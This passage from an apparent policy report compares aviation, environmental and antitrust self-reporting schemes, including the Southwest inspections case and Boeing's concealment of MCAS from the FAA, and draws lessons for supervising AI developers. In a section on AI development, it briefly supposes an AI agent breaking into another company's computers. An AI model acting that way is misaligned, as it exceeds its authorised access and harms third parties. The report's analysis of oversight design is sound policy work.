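If the FAA rejects a disclosure, it may use the entire disclosure as evidence against the airline. With this report's earlier invented figures (F = 100, L = 30, K = 12 and p = 0.2) and a 10 percent chance of a leak, the expected cost is 28.4 for silence, 15 for an accepted disclosure and 115 for a rejected one. Disclosing has a lower expected cost only if the airline thinks the chance of rejection is below about 13 percent. Inspectors who want airlines to keep disclosing therefore have a reason to accept doubtful disclosures.

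Part 193 of the FAA's regulations lowers the chance of a leak by barring the agency, with some exceptions, from releasing information that companies volunteer under designated programs. Shackelford's *FAA Will Not Disclose Information From the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2006) explains that the FAA extended this protection to the disclosure program in 2006, arguing that publication would discourage companies from volunteering information. Like the rules on bank examinations, Part 193 protects the supervisor's copy of a report better than the company's own. In 2008, when families sued over a crash, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to treat employees' reports to an airline's safety program as privileged.

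### A duty to report in Europe

The European Union makes reporting compulsory and protects the people who do it. Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, controllers, mechanics and other listed staff must report specified safety events within 72 hours. Their employer then has 72 hours to inform the authorities. The United States lacks a comparable compulsory scheme, and ASRS partly fills the gap, according to Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness for Safety Reporting*.

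Subject to national criminal law, the regulation bars EU governments from bringing proceedings over an unintentional violation they learned of only through a report. It also bars employers from penalising staff because of such a report. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk.

The word "only" makes this protection narrower than the American waiver. If a controller has already reported the low-flying pilot, the pilot's own report could still prevent a penalty in the United States, but it does not rule out proceedings in Europe. The European rule mostly ensures that reporting does not make matters worse for the pilot, and it relies on a legal duty to get people to report. A duty of this kind could also cover lawful AI use, which a waiver gives firms no reason to disclose because they face no penalty for it.

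### What the number of reports can show

ASRS received an average of about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to the NASA briefing. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million. In many of them, people reported their own mistakes. Reynard found that reporters described human error in more than 70 percent of the reports received in the first 19 years.

These totals show that people use the system, but not what share of mistakes they report. A hundred reports could mean that crews reported half of 200 mistakes or a tenth of 1,000. Reports to ASRS fell 39 percent, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020. The pandemic grounded much of the fleet in 2020, so the fall is weak evidence that people had become less willing to report.

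Other changes are harder to interpret. Recorded errors by American air traffic controllers rose from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal year 2010. The FAA attributed the rise to a new voluntary reporting program, but controllers might instead have made more mistakes. Among charter operators, monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Mid-Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that the season, safer flying or less willingness to report could explain the drop.

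The reports are not a representative sample either. A pilot gains most from the waiver when someone else has seen the mistake, so ASRS probably receives more reports of errors that show up on radar than of errors that only the crew noticed. Mechanics also file far fewer reports than pilots, sending 260 of the 8,846 received in February 2026. Airlines' own disclosures, by contrast, are mostly about maintenance. A supervisor that relied on only one of these channels would misjudge where the problems are.

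For some kinds of event, an airline can use flight data to check how many its pilots report. If the recordings show 40 landings that were too fast and pilots reported 12 of them, 70 percent went unreported. A firm that uses AI could compare its system's logs with its employees' reports in the same way, as long as the logs capture the failure.

It is easier to show that the reports get faults fixed than that they prevent crashes. In 2023 the FAA arranged a correction after an ASRS alert that two official charts showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a navigation beacon. NASA also credits the system with considerable influence on a 1981 rule against cockpit distractions during critical parts of a flight. But NASA describes the accidents prevented as unknowable, and Reynard, who believed the system had saved lives, agreed that nobody could document an event that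 did not happen.

### Southwest Airlines

Prompt disclosure does not help passengers if the supervisor fails to act on it. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage in flight, and one person died. The FAA later required airlines to inspect older 737s for cracks. On March 14, 2007, Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed some of these inspections on 46 aircraft, and it told its principal maintenance inspector at the FAA the next day.

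FAA policy required Southwest to ground the aircraft and the inspector to make sure it did. Instead, the inspector encouraged Southwest to use the disclosure program to avoid a penalty, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership Programs* (2008). The FAA accepted the disclosure on March 19, and Southwest stated that it had inspected or grounded every affected aircraft. But it operated 1,451 flights with them in the eight days after it first told the FAA, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. When it later inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five.

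The program's terms already required an airline to stop a violation immediately, so improving the written rules alone would not have been enough. The inspector could accept and close disclosures alone, and the office manager did not know how serious this one was. Southwest's manager for disclosures had worked under the same inspector at the FAA and joined the airline within two weeks of leaving. The FAA had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with such safety orders since 1999, so it depended more on what the airline chose to disclose.

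Two other FAA inspectors exposed the case. One of them had raised concerns about Southwest's compliance as early as 2003. After he objected, the FAA received an anonymous complaint about him that nobody ever substantiated, and it took him off oversight work for five months while it investigated.

The FAA then made a similar mistake with the same airline. The principal inspector's replacement let Southwest disclose that it had missed another safety order and keep flying the 55 affected aircraft, according to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Department of Transportation Again Substantiates Failure of FAA Officials to Enforce Safety Requirements* (2010). Southwest settled in March 2009 for $7.5 million, although the FAA had proposed a fine of more than $10 million for the first case alone.

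In May 2008 the FAA began requiring an office manager to approve each disclosure and a senior airline official to sign it. In 2011 it finalized a rule that bars former inspectors for two years from representing an airline they oversaw in its dealings with the FAA. The FAA declined to rotate supervisory inspectors between airlines, partly because it expected moving the principal inspectors alone to cost $12 million a year.

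The inspector general had also asked for an independent office to investigate safety concerns from FAA employees. The FAA resisted, but Congress provided for one in a 2012 law. The FAA's *2014 Annual Report* (2021) describes one of the office's investigations, which followed a supervisory inspector's complaint about the oversight of an on-demand air operator. The 2012 law also requires the FAA to check whether a newly disclosed violation has the same root cause as an earlier one.

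Follow-up remained a problem after the changes. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed to Improve FAA's Oversight of the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2014) found that 98 percent of large airlines had taken part since 2008. But in 77 of the 110 disclosures that auditors examined, inspectors had recorded no details of checking the fix. Inspectors often relied on memory to spot repeat disclosures. At one major airline, a new inspector accepted three disclosures of flights with too few flight attendants before realising that the FAA had already accepted nine similar ones.

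### What AI development lacks

Proposals to copy these schemes for AI have to allow for differences between the two industries. Many crews fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, so TWA's pilots could have used United's warning unchanged. Frontier developers each train their own models and replace them often. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) treats how to tell whether an incident involving an AI agent could recur elsewhere as an open question. An agent combines tools and data as it works, so the conditions behind a failure may never have arisen in testing.

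Firms that use AI are more like airlines than AI developers are, because many of these firms buy the same systems and could act on each other's warnings.

De-identification also works better in a large industry. Removing an airline's name from one of 100,000 reports a year hides the airline's identity fairly well. But if only a handful of companies could have trained the model described in a report, competitors and journalists may guess which one did, especially if the report has enough technical detail to be useful.

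People in aviation have a stronger shared interest in safety than AI developers do. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, and a crash at one airline can frighten customers away from others. An AI engineer is rarely in physical danger from a faulty model, and a rival's failure may bring a developer new customers. Developers still have some shared interest in safety, because a serious accident could turn the public against all of them.

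The waiver matters a lot to pilots because the FAA can stop them from flying for a living. AI engineers need no licence, so a supervisor has nothing similar to offer them. They may have more to fear from their employer, who could dismiss them or sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement. If Reynard was right that a system can work without a waiver, an AI scheme could still attract reports, but it would have to keep the reporter's identity from both the company and the supervisor.

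It is also harder to say what counts as an honest mistake with AI. A pilot can fly too low by accident. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, perhaps nobody at the developer intended that either, but someone decided how much freedom to give the agent and how closely to watch it. A supervisor would have to judge whether that decision was reasonable or, in the FAA's terms, reckless.

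Aviation also has independent investigations in addition to voluntary reports. A crash is hard to conceal, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the FAA, can demand the airline's records afterwards. Its investigation of the TWA crash brought United's near miss to wider attention. AI developers do not appear to have a permanent investigator with similar powers over them, and a failure may leave little evidence outside the company's own logs. The EU's AI Act provides for companies to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify what to record about an agent's tools or memory, and that six months may pass before anyone notices a gradual attack.

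Even well-protected reporters can describe only what they know about. Before the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, pilots could not have named the flight-control software involved, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

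## Boeing's undisclosed flight-control software

The software missing from those manuals was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It followed fixed rules and was not AI, but it could push the 737 MAX's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, and Boeing has admitted deceiving part of the FAA about when it could act.

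### What MCAS did

In 2011, facing competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing decided to put larger engines on its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low, so Boeing mounted the engines further forward and higher, which made the nose tend to rise in certain manoeuvres. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure explains in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing added the MCAS software to correct this. When a sensor indicated that the nose was pointing too far above the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

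At first MCAS could act only in a tight, high-speed turn that test pilots fly for certification and that airline passengers should never experience. Boeing described it that way to the FAA in June 2015. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign to improve how the aircraft handled near a stall. The redesign lowered the minimum speed at which MCAS could act from about Mach 0.6 (60 percent of the speed of sound) to Mach 0.2, so it could act at almost any speed the aircraft flew, including around takeoff and landing.

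MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and it could act repeatedly. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea. On March 10, 2019, false readings triggered it four times on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later.

### The half of the FAA that did not know

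One FAA group decided whether the new aircraft was airworthy. Another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, had a separate chain of command and decided how much training pilots of the older 737 would need to fly it. Boeing told the airworthiness group that it had widened MCAS's range but did not tell the Aircraft Evaluation Group, according to the statement of facts that Boeing accepted in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021).

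Boeing dealt with the training group through a small team of technical pilots led by Mark Forkner. On March 30, 2016, hours after managers approved the redesign, Forkner asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not determine whether Forkner knew. That August the training group provisionally decided that pilots would need only a computer course.

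In November 2016 Forkner flew a simulator in which MCAS seemed to come on at low speed. He told a colleague in a chat that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague replied that nobody had told them about the change. According to the statement of facts, both men then deliberately concealed the change. When an FAA employee asked about the simulator flight, Forkner did not mention it. He also twice asked the FAA to delete MCAS from its training report, saying that it acted only outside normal flight. The FAA deleted it, and airlines' manuals then left it out too.

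Boeing has admitted these facts, but Forkner has not. His lawyer said the chat was about a simulator that wasn't working properly, and a Texas jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022.

### What simulator training would have cost

A pilot could finish the computer course in hours on a tablet. Simulator training would have required airlines to use machines costing millions of dollars and to take pilots off paying flights. Boeing therefore made avoiding simulator training a design objective. In a 2011 contract, it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. By January 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

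This incentive influenced how Boeing described MCAS years before the redesign. In 2013 a group of employees noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. The description was accurate, since MCAS was technically part of Speed Trim, but it made close questioning less likely. A bank that calls a scoring tool "generative" to keep it out of its model inventory does much the same.

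Individual employees felt the pressure too. In a December 2014 email, Forkner wrote that if Boeing failed to avoid simulator training, the blame would be "thrown squarely on my shoulders".

In the reporting inequality, the cost of simulator training belongs in K, the cost of closer scrutiny. Correcting the FAA's mistake promptly would probably have brought no fine or lawsuit, so s and L were close to zero. K was about $244 million, based on Boeing's own assessment of what it saved, and prosecutors set the 2021 fine at the same amount. If Boeing expected to pay for both the fine and the training once caught, staying silent was cheaper unless the chance of getting caught exceeded 50 percent. Adding the $2.27 billion in compensation Boeing also agreed to pay lowers that threshold to about 9 percent. But Boeing owed the compensation because of the crashes and the grounding, which the people who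 kept quiet probably did not expect.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA delegates much of the work of certifying an aircraft to the manufacturer's own employees. At Boeing, these authorized representatives checked designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. The argument for delegation is that employees see things an outside inspector would miss. In 2015, one representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could mislead MCAS, and in 2016 a representative raised concerns about faulty readings and MCAS activating repeatedly. Boeing colleagues discounted the 2016 concerns, and the representatives did not report any of this to the FAA.

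The committee found other gaps between what people at Boeing knew and what the FAA knew.

| What people at Boeing knew | From | Who at the FAA knew before the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| In a simulator, a test pilot took over 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic" | 2012 | Nobody, as far as the committee could find |
| MCAS could act at low speeds | 2016 | The airworthiness group only |
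| A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on over 80 percent of the aircraft | 2017 | Nobody, as far as the committee could find |

FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four representatives knew about the 10-second test result and did not report it. Another agreed to postpone repairing the sensor warning until 2020. Boeing had no specific duty to share the test result, so withholding it broke no rule, but it was still under-reporting. The faulty warning was different because the FAA had approved the aircraft with a working one.

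In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show how many of them felt pressure over MCAS, and unhappy representatives may have been more likely to respond. FAA employees also doubted their own agency. In a draft survey from 2020, 49 percent of those who responded believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34 percent gave fear of retribution as a reason employees don't report them. A representative who risked a career at Boeing by going to the FAA had no assurance that the agency would act.

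### Individual fault or company policy

Boeing told the committee in 2020 that it had not hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly mentioned the system to the FAA by name and had called it new. Prosecutors also accepted that the misconduct was not pervasive, that few employees took part and that senior management did not facilitate it. They decided against an independent monitor partly for these reasons. The strongest point in Boeing's favour is that other employees told the airworthiness group about the redesign, which a company with a policy of hiding it from the FAA would be unlikely to do.

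There are also reasons to treat the committee's report with caution. Its Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report acknowledges that no senior officials attended the 2013 meeting, and that it is hard to know whether Boeing meant to deceive or merely used poor judgment. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, said that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could act repeatedly, or that a test pilot had struggled with it.

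But prosecutors negotiated the statement of facts with Boeing, so it may favour the company. Victims' families called it "limited" and offered the court a longer version in their *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (2024). In calculating the fine, prosecutors also counted against Boeing the fact that someone with substantial authority had taken part in the offence, condoned it or wilfully ignored it. The company, not its technical pilots, had promised Southwest the discount and made avoiding simulators a goal of the whole program. The evidence best fits a company that wanted a particular answer from the FAA and left a few employees to get it with little oversight.

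### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but deferred the prosecution for three years. Boeing agreed to pay a total of $2.51 billion: a $243.6 million fine, $1.77 billion for airlines that had lost money from the grounding, and $500 million for victims' families. Payments it had already made to airlines counted towards the total. The fine was the lowest in a range that went up to $487.2 million.

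Boeing received no credit for self-reporting because it had not promptly and voluntarily disclosed the deception to prosecutors. It received partial credit for cooperating, which prosecutors said it began to do only after frustrating their investigation for six months.

On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel came off a 737 MAX in flight (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). That May, the department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the deal fell through because Judge Reed O'Connor did not approve it (Fortune, 2025).

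In May 2025 the two sides signed a new agreement under which the department would drop the case. The agreement was worth $1.1 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash Case* (2025). It included a second fine of $243.6 million, which brought the total fines to twice what Boeing had saved on training. O'Connor criticised the agreement but dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025.

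Some of the families appealed. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). In May it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Payments from a new $444.5 million fund for the families were about to begin in September (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*).

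### Why protected reporting did not help

NASA's confidential reporting system had been open for 40 years when Forkner flew the simulator. No public record shows that anyone used it to report the wider operating range of MCAS before the first crash. No study has tested why, but the incentives may explain it.

The American schemes mainly protect people from FAA penalties, which a technical pilot who promptly corrected an honest mistake had little reason to fear. Speaking up would have hurt Boeing commercially, and no waiver could prevent that. Confidentiality could not prevent it either, because every airline would have learned of a new training requirement, whoever had prompted it. De-identification would also have given the reporter little protection, because although many engineers knew how MCAS worked, few people also knew what the FAA's training group believed. Boeing could probably have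 guessed who had reported the discrepancy.

Even a near miss did not expose MCAS. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS pushed down the nose of the same aircraft on another flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches would cut power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain recorded the warnings but not the use of the switches, so the next crew lacked the most useful fact about the near miss. After Boeing told airlines about MCAS in November 2018, American pilots did complain to NASA that their manuals were inadequate.

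The FAA might have caught the discrepancy with little extra effort, since one of its groups already had the information that the other lacked. A rule requiring the two groups to compare their descriptions of each flight-control system could have exposed it even if no one had reported it. A supervisor of AI could have the same problem if one office approves a product and another decides how much training its users need.

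In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about new aircraft, including details of systems that perform safety-critical functions without a command from the crew. Such a duty also has to cover later changes, because Boeing's 2015 description of MCAS was accurate until the company redesigned the system nine months later. Developers update AI systems far more often than Boeing redesigns aircraft, so a description given at approval could soon be out of date. A supervisor could require a firm to tell every office that relied on the earlier description about any change in what its system can do.

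## Reduced penalties for firms that report themselves

Prosecutors gave Boeing no credit for self-reporting because the company had not come forward. Most of what researchers know about such credit comes from pollution control. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived fines for firms that report their own violations under its Audit Policy. Nearly 28,000 facilities had used the policy by 2020, according to EPA (2021). The agency also keeps records on facilities that did not use it, so economists can compare the two groups.

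### What the EPA offers

An EPA fine normally takes back what the firm saved by breaking the rule (the "economic benefit") and adds a punishment (the "gravity-based penalty"). Under EPA (2000), a firm that meets nine conditions owes no gravity-based penalty, and a firm that meets all but the first owes a quarter of it. For example, a factory that skips $20,000 of required waste tests and would normally owe a $100,000 gravity-based penalty pays $120,000 in total if an inspector catches it, $45,000 if it meets all but the first condition, and $20,000 if it meets all nine. The EPA will also generally not recommend criminal prosecution.

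Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, lists the conditions:

1. The firm found the violation through an audit or a systematic program of self-checks.
2. No law, permit or settlement required the check that found it.
3. The firm told the EPA within 21 days of finding it.
4. It did so before anyone announced an inspection or investigation or gave notice of a lawsuit.
5. It corrected the violation within 60 days, unless there were technical obstacles, and repaired any harm.
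6. It worked out the cause and took steps to prevent a repeat.
7. The facility had no closely related violation in the past three years, and the parent company's other facilities had none in the past five.
8. The violation caused no serious harm or imminent danger, and did not breach an order or settlement.
9. The firm cooperates and hands over the documents the EPA requests.

The first condition rewards firms for looking for problems, since a firm that finds a violation by chance gets a smaller penalty reduction than one that was searching. The second denies credit for violations found through checks that the law already requires. Industry Today's *EPA Clarifies Audit Policy on Disclosed Violations* explains that a factory generally gets no credit for illegal discharges it discovers through monitoring that its permit requires. If lawmakers copied this condition for AI, a developer would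 earn no credit for reporting the result of a safety test that the law obliged it to run. Lawmakers would have to rely entirely on the penalty for silence to get such results reported.

The eighth condition, which excludes violations that caused serious harm or danger, is riskier to copy. The EPA has refused credit on this ground fewer than a dozen times, according to EHS Daily Advisor. One of those cases involved an evacuation and another an employee's death. The low number could mean that the EPA reads the exclusion narrowly, or that firms that have caused serious harm don't apply. NASA's aviation scheme also excludes accidents, but a plane crash is hard to hide. A serious AI incident may be visible only in the developer's logs, so a scheme that excluded serious harm would offer no reduced penalty for the reports a supervisor most needs.

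### Firms report more when inspectors are near

Short and Toffel (2008, *Coerced Confessions*) assembled data on the Audit Policy to find out what leads firms to report themselves. Facilities were more likely to do so if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement.

Stafford reached a similar result with records of about 631,000 hazardous-waste facilities, of which 325 disclosed a violation in 2001. Almost nine in ten facilities had gone five years without an inspection. A typical facility was about twice as likely to disclose if it had been inspected in that time, but the probability was still only about 0.04 percent a year, compared with about 0.02 percent without an inspection. Facilities that generated the most waste were about seven times as likely to disclose as the typical one. They were also inspected more often, and handling more waste gave them more chances to commit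 violations.

The basic model of self-reporting helps explain this. The typical facility in Stafford's study had a 1.87 percent chance of inspection in a year. Even if an inspector were certain to find the violation, a fine of 100 would have an expected cost of only 1.87, so the firm would need a discount of more than 98 percent to gain by reporting. Full credit under the Audit Policy is large enough, but the 75 percent credit is not. A typical facility with a recent violation had a 15.33 percent chance of inspection in a year, or about a 56 percent chance of at least one inspection over five years. If the violation would stay visible that long, even the 75 percent credit could be worth taking.

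Stafford compared how two kinds of state law affected disclosure. Some states gave firms immunity from civil penalties for violations they disclosed, which roughly doubled the chance of disclosure. Others made audit documents privileged, which kept them out of court and agency proceedings. Privilege alone had no detectable effect. Stafford's explanation is that privilege makes auditing less risky but gives a firm no direct reason to disclose what it finds. Confidentiality did well in the invented example used earlier to compare remedies, but the risk there was that the report itself might leak, and these laws protected the audit behind the report.

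One study, however, found no sign that inspections or enforcement encouraged disclosure. It compared 551 companies that used the Audit Policy in 1999 and 2000 with 551 that the EPA had caught. But every company in the second group had already attracted the agency's attention, so the comparison could easily miss an effect of being watched. By contrast, many firms told the EPA that a main reason for auditing was to find violations before inspectors did, according to a 2015 EPA notice. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* describes later work by Short on facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, which found that watching firms was more effective than warning them at getting them to keep their promises to police themselves.

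No agency has been studied offering reduced penalties for self-reporting without also inspecting. The evidence strongly suggests that few firms would report under such a policy, since few did even with inspections. In 2001, about 5 in every 10,000 hazardous-waste facilities disclosed a violation, while inspectors visited 3 percent of facilities and found violations at about a third of those. Inspectors choose suspicious sites, so the rate across all facilities was probably lower. If it was one in ten, about one violator in 200 reported itself.

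For AI, this makes credit a poor substitute for examiners who can read a model's test results and logs.

### What firms choose to confess

Pfaff and colleagues compared the violations that firms disclosed with those that the EPA detected. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and over 90 percent concerned reporting or record-keeping. This pattern seems to have lasted. According to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations*, firms made roughly 545 disclosures a year through the EPA's online system, and more than half involved a law that requires firms to tell the authorities which hazardous chemicals they hold and release.

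Firms may confess small faults to earn goodwill, or to draw attention away from larger ones. They may also do so because the policy excludes serious harm and requires correction within 60 days, which is cheap for a late form but may not be for a broken pollution filter. A firm also keeps more of the discount on a paperwork violation, because the violation saved it little and so leaves little economic benefit to repay.

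Paperwork violations can matter. Firefighters need to know what is stored in a burning warehouse, for example. A firm that never filed its chemical inventory has under-reported in the same way as a bank that leaves an AI system off its model inventory. Reduced penalties for self-reporting might therefore work better for undeclared AI use than for AI failures, provided that the law requires firms to declare the use and fines them if they don't.

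Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested whether self-reporting predicts good behavior. They compared facilities that disclosed violations with others in the same industry that had identical numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The matched sample contained 19,986 facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, including 688 that disclosed. The outcomes were inspections and, for facilities that had to report them, abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks.

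| After disclosure, compared with similar facilities | All disclosers | Clean recent record | Recent violation or enforcement action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal toxic releases a year | 20% fewer | 23% fewer | No clear change |
| Inspections a year | 17% fewer | 23% fewer | No clear change |

The facilities had averaged 1.7 such releases a year, so those that disclosed violations avoided about one every three years. These releases were separate from the violations they had disclosed, which suggests that some had started to run their plants more carefully. But matching cannot show that the Audit Policy caused the change. A new plant manager might order an audit, report the violations it found and replace the old tanks, and might have done the same without a reduced penalty. The difference between facilities with good and bad records was also only weakly significant for releases.

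Stafford found a much larger reward for disclosure, and found it even for facilities with poor records, for which Toffel and Short found none. A disclosure in 2001 cut the chance of inspection in 2002 by about four-fifths on average. For the typical facility with a poor record, the chance fell from 15.33 percent to 0.08 percent, about the same as for a facility with a good record that disclosed.

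The studies cover different laws, and Stafford looked only one year ahead while Toffel and Short followed facilities for up to five. An estimate so close to zero, based on few disclosers, is also somewhat suspect. If Stafford is right, a firm with something to hide can make an inspection in the next year less likely by reporting a minor violation. Inspectors are harder to fool if Toffel and Short are right. When Toffel and Short asked inspectors about this, one said a disclosure would make her less suspicious, and another said that a facility making one mistake was probably making others.

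A supervisor of AI could limit the risk by comparing what each firm discloses with what examiners find at the firm. If a developer reports 30 mislabelled test files and no failures, but examiners find three failures in its logs, the supervisor should not suspend inspections of that developer.

### Why a race to confess needs several guilty firms

Competition authorities give firms that secretly agree to fix prices a reason to confess, even when the chance of detection is low. The first member of a cartel to report it can escape prosecution, while the others face full penalties, so each has to worry that another will report first.

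In a simple example, two firms in a cartel each expect another 40 in profit from it, and each has a 20 percent chance of being caught and fined 100. If neither confesses, each expects to gain 20. If one confesses first, it gives up the profit and pays no fine, and the other loses 100. A firm therefore does better to confess if it thinks the chance of its partner confessing is above about 17 percent. Each firm also knows that its partner is making the same calculation, so a rumor can be enough to break the cartel.

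Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tested whether leniency works, using all the US cartel cases brought from 1985 to 2005. The Justice Department had strengthened its leniency program in 1993. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so Miller inferred the effect from the timing of discoveries. For example, if 100 cartels exist and the authorities find 10 a year, a leniency program that doubled the rate of discovery would raise that to 20. If it also deterred firms from forming cartels, until only 40 existed, the authorities would find 8. Better detection should therefore produce a jump in cases, and deterrence should later push them below the original level.

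The cases fitted this pattern, though other changes in enforcement could have contributed. A similar analysis of the European Commission's 1996 program found no evidence that it made collusion harder, but the data ended in 2003, soon after the Commission had revised the program.

Cartels can exploit leniency too. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) shows in theory that firms colluding on several products may form a "sacrificial" cartel in a less valuable product and confess to it, to make convictions over the more valuable products less likely. The EPA's critics have a similar worry about firms that report paperwork violations.

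A developer that hides a fault in its own model has no partner that could confess first. In the example, the chance that another guilty firm confesses is then zero, so the developer always does better by staying silent. Rival developers can't claim the reward, because they took no part and probably don't know about the fault. Firms could race to confess if a model's supplier and a bank using it had both hidden the same failure, or if two developers had agreed to keep a shared weakness secret.

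An engineer who might go to the authorities gives a company a reason to report itself first, much as the risk that one cartel member will confess pushes the others to confess. The reason is stronger if the engineer is eligible for a reward. But the threat is weaker than in a cartel, because the engineer risks a career by speaking up, whereas a cartel member that confesses first avoids punishment.

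### The Justice Department's offer to companies

Most other corporate crimes now come under a single Department of Justice policy, issued on March 10, 2026. Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Criminal Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) describes it as largely an extension of the Criminal Division's policy, which was revised in May 2025. Cartel cases keep their own program, as Covington's *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) notes.

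A company receives a decision not to prosecute, called a declination, if it voluntarily discloses the crime, cooperates fully and puts things right, and there are no aggravating circumstances, such as especially serious harm or a recent similar offence. The 2025 version changed this from a presumption to a firm promise, and the 2026 version kept it. The company must still give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims.

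According to JD Supra's *Department of Justice Releases Nationwide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), a disclosure counts as voluntary only if it is prompt and in good faith. In general, the company must also come forward before the Justice Department knows of the misconduct and before an investigation or exposure is imminent. Whistleblower cases are an exception. Under the 2025 version, a company that received an employee's internal complaint could still earn a declination (a decision not to prosecute) if it reported within 120 days, even if the employee had already told the department. The exception gives companies time to investigate but weakens their incentive to report before the whistleblower does.

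A company that reported itself to an agency other than the Justice Department used to risk losing credit for self-disclosure. Some of those disclosures may now qualify, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026). This matters for AI because a firm would probably report an AI problem to its supervisor before going to prosecutors.

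A company that narrowly fails to qualify, for example because it reported in good faith but too late, gets a smaller reward. Lawyers call these cases "near misses". According to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ Releases New Uniform Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), the company normally gets a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years, no outside monitor, and 50 to 75 percent off the fine. The 2025 version of the policy offered 75 percent.

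Boeing's fine range in 2021 started at $243.6 million. Taking those discounts off that amount would have left a fine of $61 million to $122 million. The largest saving, about $183 million, is only 7 percent of the $2.51 billion that Boeing agreed to pay in total.

A&O Shearman points out that the policy covers companies, not individuals. The department says that early reports help it to "quickly pursue culpable individuals". A manager who hid an AI failure may therefore go to prison because of the company's report. If that manager also decides what reaches the company's lawyers, the company may never learn that it has something to disclose.

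Prosecutors also judge a company's compliance program, its arrangements for preventing and detecting crime. In September 2024 the department added questions about AI to the guide prosecutors use, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*. The questions cover whether the company has assessed the risks of the AI it uses, who is accountable for the AI, and how the company guards against deliberate or reckless misuse by insiders. They also cover what human judgment the company checks the AI against, and how quickly the company can detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with its values. A bank that uses AI to screen payments for money laundering, for instance, would need to show that somebody tests whether the system misses suspicious payments.

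These questions give a company some reason to keep an inventory of its AI and records of its failures, but the reason is strong only for a company that expects to face prosecutors. Having a faulty model is usually not a crime, so the policy matters mainly when somebody has lied about one to a supervisor, customers or investors, and by then the best time to report the fault has passed.

### Buying off deterrence

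Critics object that credit for self-reporting lets firms escape punishment. If a firm that confesses faces no penalty, it can break the rule, keep the savings and confess when it seems likely to be caught.

Kaplow and Shavell's answer is to fine a firm that confesses about as much as it could expect to pay if it stayed silent. The Audit Policy is more generous because it waives the whole gravity-based penalty, but on paper it still makes the firm repay whatever it saved by breaking the rule. Stafford explains that this leaves the firm no reason to violate the rule deliberately and then confess.

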